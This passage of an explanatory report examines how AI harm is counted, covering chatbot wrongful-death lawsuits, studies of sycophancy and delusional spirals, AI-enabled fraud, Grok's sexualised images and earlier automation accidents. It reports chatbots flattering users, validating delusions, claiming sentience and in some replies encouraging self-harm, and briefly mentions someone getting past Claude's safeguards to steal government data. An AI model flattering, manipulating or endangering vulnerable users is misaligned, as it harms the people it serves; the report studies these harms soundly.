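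Incident databases miss consumer harm too. People often talk to chatbots alone, and Jiao and colleagues note that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. Scam victims may be too embarrassed to come forward. Some enterprise failures, such as a nationwide payment network outage, are impossible to hide, although the company might still hide AI's role.

Enterprise failures are probably more under-counted than consumer ones, especially when they do modest damage to many people who don't know about each other. When someone dies after long conversations with a famous chatbot, relatives can find the transcript, and the company's name makes the death news. If a regional insurer wrongly refuses a thousand claims, each claimant sees only their own letter. This argument rests on incentives and visibility, because nobody has measured what share of either kind of failure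 comes to light.

### From recorded cases to real ones

If that share were known, the correction would be simple:

real cases = recorded cases ÷ share of cases that come to light

The shares in the next table are invented. The last row accounts for chance in which cases surface, assuming each case surfaces independently of the others.

| | Consumer AI | Enterprise AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 10 | 10 |
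| Share that comes to light | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Implied real cases | 50 | 500 |
| 95% range | 24 to 92 | 240 to 920 |

In this example, the database holds ten records for each side, but enterprise AI has done ten times as much harm. The ranges don't overlap, so luck alone can't explain the difference. But the result depends entirely on the invented shares of cases that get recorded. If only one in 100 consumer cases were recorded, the same ten records would imply 1,000 real cases, and consumer AI would be ahead by two to one. Two people can therefore do the arithmetic correctly on the same database and reach opposite conclusions.

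Using a single reporting rate for all harms on one side is also too simple, because a death is much more likely to come to light than a lost job. Suppose the ten enterprise records are four deaths and six lost jobs, and that half of such deaths but only one in 200 such job losses are reported. The real totals would be eight deaths and 1,200 lost jobs. The database would then be a fair guide to which side caused the first death, but nearly useless for comparing the two sides' running totals of harm.

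Trends can mislead in the same way. If 500 cases occur every year, and journalists get better at recognizing them so that the share reported rises from one in 50 to one in ten, the annual count goes from 10 to 50. AI harm would seem to have increased fivefold, even though the number of real cases hadn't changed.

### How to find the true rates

Random audits would be the most direct method. An auditor could draw 1,000 refused benefit claims at random and ask experienced staff to decide each one again without seeing the model's answer. If they found three serious errors, the estimated rate would be 0.3%, or 3,000 for every million refusals. With so few errors, the 95% range would be wide, from about 600 to 8,700 per million, but the estimate would not depend on whether any victim had complained. Chatbots are harder to audit this way. A random sample of conversations would show how often the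 advice was dangerous but not what the user did next. To learn that, researchers would need to link conversations to hospital or coroners' records, which would raise privacy problems.

Researchers can also estimate the total number of cases of one kind of harm by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a regulator's complaint files contain 40 wrongly refused insurance claims, journalists have found 20, and four cases are on both lists. The journalists found four of the regulator's 40, or one in ten. If they found the same share of all cases, their 20 suggest a total of about 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. The method fails if a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. The existing AI databases have this problem because they all rely on the news and tend to pick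 up the same famous cases. Comparing them would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Court rulings and regulators' decisions would make a better second list, and the OECD has said it plans to add them to its monitor.

Hoffmann favours mandatory incident reporting, partly because it would provide technical details about the AI system that outsiders can't see. Mandatory reporting would probably reveal a larger share of enterprise failures, but organisations can only report failures they have noticed. Chicago's police, for example, could not have reported ShotSpotter's effect on emergency calls until somebody measured it. Reporting would therefore work best alongside random audits, which would show how much the reports leave out.

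Even a complete count of failures would not show how often systems fail relative to how much they are used. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure, such as miles driven, conversations held or claims decided. Robotaxi companies can count miles and chatbot companies can count conversations, but for most enterprise AI, the adoption surveys give only the number of firms using it.

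## What harm have chatbots done to their own users?

Chatbot companies rarely learn what happens to users after a conversation. The public evidence, mostly from lawsuits, a support group, and chat logs that users or their families gave to researchers, shows that chatbots have sometimes endorsed delusions and encouraged people who were thinking about suicide. It is much harder to establish how many of those people would have come to harm anyway.

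### The lawsuits

In October 2024, two groups of lawyers filed what they describe as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app where users create and talk to AI characters. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) recounts an early dispute over whether the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech at all. Calvert favours constitutional protection for chatbots and notes that it would probably defeat most claims of this kind.

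In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this suit and several others. Google had rehired the app's founders and licensed some of its technology. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups behind the suit, still listed it as active in mid-February. The settlement is weak evidence about what caused Setzer's death, because a company may pay to avoid a long and embarrassing trial even if it expects to win.

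The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, made a more detailed argument about cause when they sued in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations but used that ability only for things like requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

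OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

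Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still write something harmful in other messages. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that Raine would have died even without ChatGPT, but users with that history are also the ones a bad reply could hurt most.

*Raine* is now one of 12 suits against OpenAI that Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated on 3 February 2026, which means that one judge handles the questions they share (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and Raine's father opposed it. The original petition covered eight cases, five about users who died and three brought by living users. One of the four cases added later concerns a third party, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid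 delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025).

By 1 December 2026 the group had grown from 12 to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That count comes from a single local outlet but is plausible. On 14 October, the day eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco, which they expected to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The group has grown partly because law firms now advertise for clients with such claims.

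A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, a doctrine that can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. Even if the families win that argument, they must still show that the defect caused the harm.

The most recent death among these cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into increasingly dark philosophical conversations. According to the complaint, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he raised suicide. If this account, which so far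 comes only from the family's side, is accurate, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness in its defence, as it did in *Raine*. The death also came months after OpenAI announced changes in August 2025 to make ChatGPT refer distressed users to real-world help.

Some adults have sued over medical advice or the worsening of a mental illness. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into delusion and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The pastor's claim may be easier to test, because doctors can say what the right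 advice would have been and roughly how much difference prompt treatment makes, while nobody can say as confidently what would have prevented a particular suicide.

### How a conversation could turn dangerous

In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs' lawyers blame a combination of design features, including flattery, memory of intimate details, a human-like manner and constant availability. Researchers have begun to test parts of that explanation.

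The harm starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the models towards agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted that chatbot more. Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, the results are good evidence that flattery caused these effects, but they concern ordinary quarrels and provide little direct evidence about delusions or suicide.

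*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the severe cases. The study used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The model checked each message for 28 features, such as flattery or a claim to be sentient, and on a sample of 560 messages its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attached grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by calling one idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

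These logs show what the chatbots wrote, which a complaint cannot establish. But the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the percentages describe only conversations that had already gone wrong. An ordinary user asking for help with a spreadsheet might also get plenty of flattery without being harmed.

Memory can then carry a belief from one conversation to the next. A new chat may begin from the theory that the user and the chatbot developed last week, rather than from something closer to a fresh opinion. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI introduced memory across chats in April 2025, the same month it acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. The timing makes it hard to tell how much memory adds by itself. Some users also carried context between chats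 by hand. One person in the chat-log study pasted the same ritual message into conversation after conversation to preserve the chatbot's personality.

Safeguards may also weaken during long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged of ChatGPT in August 2025. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) investigated why by simulating 4,200 conversations between six chatbots and invented users played by another model. Each user had two equally distressed versions, only one of which held a delusion, such as the belief that the AI was a god. The chatbots recognised the distress about equally well in both versions, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the deluded one towards help. These failures were more common the further a chatbot had already accepted the user's premises. Sympathy for the user's feelings did not have the same effect, which suggests that a chatbot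 can be kind to a deluded person without agreeing with them.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The low rates are encouraging because Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the California litigation as arising from GPT-4o, an older model. But each simulated conversation lasted only 16 turns, while some people in the chat-log study exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months. About 12% of the chats in that study were with GPT-5, and Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content.

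Isolation is the last step in the proposed sequence. Someone who talks mainly to a chatbot has fewer friends and relatives around to question a strange idea or notice a crisis. In the chat logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages. These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, because lonely people may seek out chatbots and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to declare their love.

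A chatbot's reply matters most when a user mentions suicide. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. That 10% is only about seven replies, so the true rate could be quite different, but even one such reply is a serious failure. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The chatbots also handled violent thoughts towards others badly.

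The individual steps are better supported than the whole chain. There is experimental evidence that flattery changes people's judgement, and evidence from simulations that delusional conversations weaken safeguards. But nobody has followed a large group of healthy users to see whether flattering replies lead to delusions, or compared them with similar people who used a less flattering chatbot.

### 185 accounts of harm

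Morrin and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for those who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. The reports arrived between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and answers with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

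| What the 185 accounts describe | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 102 | 55.1% |
| Delusions that the chatbot validated | 50 | 27.0% |
| Social isolation | 105 | 56.8% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 61 | 33.0% |
| Loss of a job | 31 | 16.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11 | 5.9% |
| Death by suicide | 4 | 2.2% |

The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 49% of the 102 accounts that clearly described delusions. The most common theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47 of them. All four deaths come from second-hand accounts.

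Most of the people in these accounts were adults, unlike the teenagers at the centre of the best-known lawsuits. Their median age was 35, and only 13 of the 185 were under 18. About a third had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but in 45% of cases the raters suspected a new illness. Both figures are uncertain, because relatives may not know about a diagnosis and the raters agreed only modestly about which illnesses were new. The raters agreed only moderately even on whether an account described delusions.

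A sample like this can't show how common the problem is, because people chose to report and nobody knows how many others had the same experience but never heard of the group.

The study can't show cause either. Everyone in the sample had used a chatbot and every account reported harm, so there is no comparison group. Some ChatGPT users would develop delusions in any year anyway, and people have long built delusions around the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients who believed that invisible wires connected an "influencing machine" to their beds. A patient today might have a similar delusion about a chatbot that played no part in causing the illness. The important difference is that a chatbot can reply, and in about half of the delusional cases it apparently agreed.

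The timing is weak evidence that flattery did damage. In most of the 86 accounts with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025, around and after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But this could also reflect the rapid growth in chatbot use, and a survey that opened in August 2025 would tend to attract people with recent experiences. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as a preliminary signal.

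Medical records avoid some of these problems because patients don't have to blame a chatbot to appear in them. Olsen and colleagues, whose work Moore and colleagues cite, searched a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have contributed to harm. That figure could be too low, since a psychiatrist who never asks about chatbots won't record them. The chat-log study is not fully independent of the 185 accounts. The Human Line Project supplied some of the study's logs, so the same people may appear in both.

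### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who die by suicide, whatever the product does. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die this way each year. For the 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2026, the expected number is:

900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year

At the world suicide rate, more than 220 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each day even if ChatGPT had no effect. This figure is rough because users differ from the world population in age, country and health. Most of these people would have used ChatGPT in the weeks before they died, because they were weekly users, and some would have told it how they felt. Some families would therefore find painful conversations on their relatives' phones even if the chatbot had replied perfectly.

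In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. If the shares are the same today, with 1.2 billion users, the figures would be 1.8 million and 840,000. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. The estimates count people in distress from any cause, so they measure how many people a good or bad reply could affect.

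The base rate is a reason to be cautious about individual cases, but it isn't evidence that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 810 extra deaths a year. That is more than 24 times the number of cases in the California group, several of which involve no death. The number of lawsuits therefore can't show whether a chatbot causes no deaths or hundreds a year. National suicide statistics wouldn't show this either, because they also change with the economy, health care and how officials record deaths.

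The same arithmetic applies to benefits. A chatbot that lowered the suicide rate by 1% would prevent about 810 deaths a year, and none of those people would appear in a database or a court file. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more with an AI therapy chatbot than others did on a waiting list, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. Aquilina and colleagues note that the earlier therapy chatbots Woebot and Tess reduced symptoms in the short term, but that systematic reviews of such tools found limited advantage over other active treatments. General-purpose chatbots could still help many people who have no therapist, though results from tools designed for therapy are a poor guide to what happens when someone confides in ChatGPT.

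### A study that could find the effect

Comparing heavy chatbot users with everyone else would probably mislead, because distress can drive people to chatbots, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. Following the same people over time helps account for lasting differences between them, such as a family history of illness, but not for changes such as losing a job, which may lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to become more suicidal.

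A randomised rollout would deal with this problem. A company with a new safeguard or a less flattering model could choose at random which accounts receive it first, then compare later deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups. Companies often release changes gradually, so the second group need not wait longer than usual. Researchers would need linked health records, as they would for an audit of conversations. The comparison would measure only the effect of the safeguard or the new model, because measuring the effect of having chatbots at all would require a group without access to them.

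Even this design needs a very large number of participants to detect an effect on deaths. The next table assumes a baseline of 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, one year of follow-up, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Increase in the suicide rate | Extra deaths a year among 900 million users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
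| 1% | 810 | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 8,100 | 18 million |
| 100% | 81,000 | 260,000 |

A study of a few hundred thousand people could therefore detect a doubling of the risk, but detecting a 10% increase would take tens of millions. Even a year-long study that split all 900 million users into two equal groups would reliably detect only effects of about 2% or more. Researchers would need fewer people if they focused on users whose conversations already show signs of suicidal planning, because deaths are more common among them, or if they counted emergency admissions as well as deaths.

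Only the chatbot companies can run such a trial at the necessary scale. Moore and colleagues recommend a more modest step, that companies share anonymised records of harmful events and borderline cases with outside researchers and public health authorities. Those records would include cases that never reached a lawyer or a support group, though they would not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

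## How much harm comes from people using AI tools against others?

Most of the chatbot lawsuits concern harm to the person who chose the chatbot, but in misuse, the user harms someone else. For example, a criminal might clone a finance director's voice with a cheap app and persuade a clerk to wire out the company's money. The app is a consumer product, but the victim is a firm that never used it, and no AI system has malfunctioned. Both labels would mislead here, because "consumer harm" suggests that the app endangers its ordinary customers, and "enterprise harm" suggests that the firm's own AI was at fault, when it may not have any.

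Misuse accounts for between a fifth and a half of recorded AI incidents, depending on who is counting. Losses and numbers of victims are better measures of harm, but it is harder to determine how much of that harm would have happened without AI, since fraud, blackmail and murder all existed long before it.

### Fraud and impersonation

The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 complaints in 2025 involved AI, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of reported losses.

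| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | 135 |
| Romance and similar scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | 626 |
| Extortion | $122m | $3m | 2.4% | 1,764 |
| Ransomware | $32m | $0 | 0% | 16 |
| All types, including others | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | 22,364 |

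In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a boss and asks for a payment. Investment fraud is by far the largest type. The criminal gains the victim's trust, then directs them to a fake trading site that shows invented profits. AI lets one scammer generate thousands of conversations that all look different, and make fake videos of a celebrity or executive endorsing the scheme. Scams were also the largest group in the AI Incident Database's additions between February and April 2026, making up 22 of the 109 entries. One of Atherton's examples is an Ohio man who reportedly authorised $20,000 in charges after seeing a fake video of Elton John. Others involve fake videos of Albanian, Croatian and Bulgarian public figures selling medical products, which suggests that AI has made it worthwhile to target small language groups.

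Online scams were already run on an industrial scale before criminals had AI tools, though. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams as largely the work of organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them, so AI is partly replacing labour that cost the criminals very little. Reported losses from all online crime grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. There is no obvious jump in losses for AI to explain, but it may still have contributed a lot, because losses might otherwise have levelled off.

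The $893 million could be too low or too high. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise that AI was involved. But the label covers any complaint that contains AI-related information, so it may include scams that merely advertised a fake "AI trading" product. Some victims would also have lost money even if the scammers hadn't used AI. Losses in AI-related investment complaints averaged about $145,000, 22% more than in investment complaints overall, but this may be because people with large losses describe their cases in more detail and so are more likely to mention AI.

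If AI increases a scammer's takings by 25%, only about $179 million of the $893 million is extra harm. But if scammers used AI in half of all investment fraud, with the same 25% gain, that crime alone would account for about $865 million in extra harm. Both assumptions are invented, and the official figure is compatible with either result.

Much of this loss is serious for the victims. Those aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $112,000 on average, which could be most of a person's retirement savings.

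### Sexual images made without consent

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. On 29 December 2025 it gained a feature that let users upload photographs of strangers, edit them to show the person in underwear or a bikini, and post the results, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

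The group reached these figures by sampling 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images, as The Decoder explains. With help from an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as probably showing children. Because there were only 101 such cases, the estimated number of images of children has a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone. A bigger problem is that the group didn't look at users' prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

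Other counts support the general picture but not the exact estimate of 3 million. AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 81% of those people appeared to be women. Peryton Intelligence counted 199,612 requests on 2 January, the busiest day. That is below the estimate's average of 273,000 sexualised images a day, so either many requests produced several images or Peryton counted more narrowly.

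AI's contribution is clearer here than in fraud. Faking a convincing nude once took some skill with editing software, but a Grok user needed only a photograph and a short request, and could publish the result on the same site. AI also changes sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual pictures of a victim. They usually need to get a real one from the victim, but an image generator can make a fake from an ordinary photograph. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025 but only 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion of any kind. Victims usually know when a nude picture of them is fake, so they should recognise AI's role more often than victims of investment fraud do, though shame may stop them from reporting it.

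The harm from these images is hard to compare with deaths or lost savings. Some victims may become gravely ill or lose their jobs, and images of child abuse are a serious crime even when neither happens. But there is no good count of how many people in Grok's images suffered these effects, and three million images could represent far fewer than three million victims.

### Violence and the duty to warn

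No official body publishes a total for killings in which the attacker consulted a chatbot, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the accused man had asked ChatGPT about weapons and when the campus would be busy (Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026)). Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI a year after the shooting. OpenAI said it was not responsible and had shared information with the police (Fortune, 2026).

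The case in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is mainly about what OpenAI knew. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother, then five students and an educational assistant at the local school, and then herself. OpenAI had earlier banned her ChatGPT account because of what she wrote, but she opened a second one (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Victims' families and witnesses had filed 37 lawsuits by early September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*), and the province later sued too. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told the police. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are.

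In the Florida case, AI may have contributed very little to the attack. If the accused man could have found the same facts in a few minutes with a search engine, the chatbot saved him time but didn't make the attack possible. The chat logs might show something worse, such as encouragement, but the attorney general's account is based on an initial review. The Tumbler Ridge conversations have been even harder for outsiders to assess, and a California judge ordered their release only in December 2026 (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

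Unlike a library book, a chatbot also gives its company a chance to notice an attack in advance, but this is difficult at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose one in a million of its 1.2 billion weekly users is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag 1,080 real planners and about 120,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. Reporting every alert would swamp the police. That difficulty is a weaker excuse in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI had already found the account worrying enough to ban. Whether a warning would have saved anyone depends on what the police would have done with it.

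### Intrusion and extortion against companies

The FBI's figures on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, are nearly useless for measuring AI's role. Only 16 of 3,611 complaints mentioned AI, and those reported no losses, but victims usually can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot. Reported losses across all ransomware complaints average about $9,000 per complaint, which is far too low. They normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some companies report no figure at all.

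Security companies publish more dramatic numbers about AI-driven attacks, but these may be unreliable. The companies sell defences, mostly see their own customers' networks, and often have to guess whether an attacker used AI, because a phishing email written by a chatbot can look just like one written by a person.

Atherton's list for February to April 2026 includes five cases of cybersecurity and related misuse. In one, somebody reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude and used it to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government. In another, an autonomous attack agent from CodeWall reportedly got into the database behind an AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey. These cases are good evidence that AI can help with real intrusions, but we can learn little from them about how often it does or whether the same attackers would have failed without it.

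The potential for serious harm is still greater than the recorded losses suggest. According to the FBI, the most reported kinds of ransomware hit manufacturing, health care and government hardest, and locking a hospital's system can delay patients' treatment. The FBI's figures also end in 2025, and AI models have since become much better at finding software flaws. This helps defenders too, but they then have to rush to patch the flaws AI finds.

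### Who could stop it?

Each kind of misuse involves several parties before it does damage. The next table gives a rough judgement of what each can do.

| | Model maker | Platform carrying the content | Bank, firm or police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Little, since scam messages resemble ordinary sales talk | Remove fake adverts and profiles | Question or delay a payment |
| Sexual images | A lot, by refusing to undress real people | Block and remove images | Little before publication |
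| Violence | Refuse help, close accounts, warn police | Usually not involved | Act on a warning |
| Intrusion | Refuse help, close accounts | Usually not involved | A lot, through backups, patches and login checks |

Model makers have the same weakness in every row of the table, because a criminal banned by one company can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or download a model and run it without any company monitoring its use. About 74% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover once sent, so a bank may have to intervene when the customer first moves money out. Contacting victims while a scam is still under way seems to help. The FBI credits one programme that does this, Operation Level Up, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

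Model makers are best placed to prevent harm from sexual images because their models can refuse to create them, while platforms can only limit how far they spread. In September 2026 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gave technology firms a few weeks to put in place measures against illegal intimate images. Closely linked companies controlled both Grok and the platform, X, and neither safeguard worked. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had published on the risks of its service.

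### Does misuse belong in the comparison?

One could reasonably leave misuse out, because a fraudster or a gunman decides to hurt someone, and people don't usually count bank robbers' getaways as harm from cars. OpenAI makes a legal version of this argument in the Florida cases, saying that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Including misuse would also distort the comparison, because consumer AI would get the blame for nearly every scam that involved a chatbot.

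The Grok episode is the best evidence that making abuse easier increases it. The number of people willing to undress a stranger's photograph can't have changed much in the last week of December, but the number of images rose enormously once X's users had an easy way to make them. Publicity also contributed. The Decoder dates the start of the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. But Musk owns the product, so his promotion of it hardly weakens the point.

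The restrictions that followed are less clear evidence, because without a count of images from before and after, nobody can say how much they reduced the abuse. xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January, and five days later X restricted edits that undress real people. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented.

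Human intent doesn't settle the legal question either. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the test for causation in California negligence cases is whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, and more than one party can meet that test.

The fairest approach is to count misuse separately and attribute to consumer AI only the harm that its products add. By that rule, most of Grok's altered photographs count as consumer harm, while the Florida shooting may not if ChatGPT supplied only facts that were easy to find elsewhere. It is harder to tell how much of the $893 million in fraud AI added. Police who seize a scam centre's records could help by comparing how much its workers stole before and after they started using AI.

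## What do accidents with earlier automation show?

In most cases of misuse, the AI does what its user wants, whereas in an accident nobody wants the outcome and the checks on the machine fail to catch its error. Incident databases rarely explain why those checks failed. Official investigators of earlier automation could demand records and interview staff, and reconstructed some accidents almost second by second. None of these accidents involved a language model, but they are some of the best evidence on how a machine's error gets past the people supervising it.

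### Knight Capital's runaway orders

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

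Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the whole order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, so the old function would no longer stop when an order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

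Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw huge positions building up in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

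The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold but didn't own. If those positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in under a second, so no employee could have reacted in time to enforce the limit. Engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too.

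Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC (2013)). Its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

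### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected the plane's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

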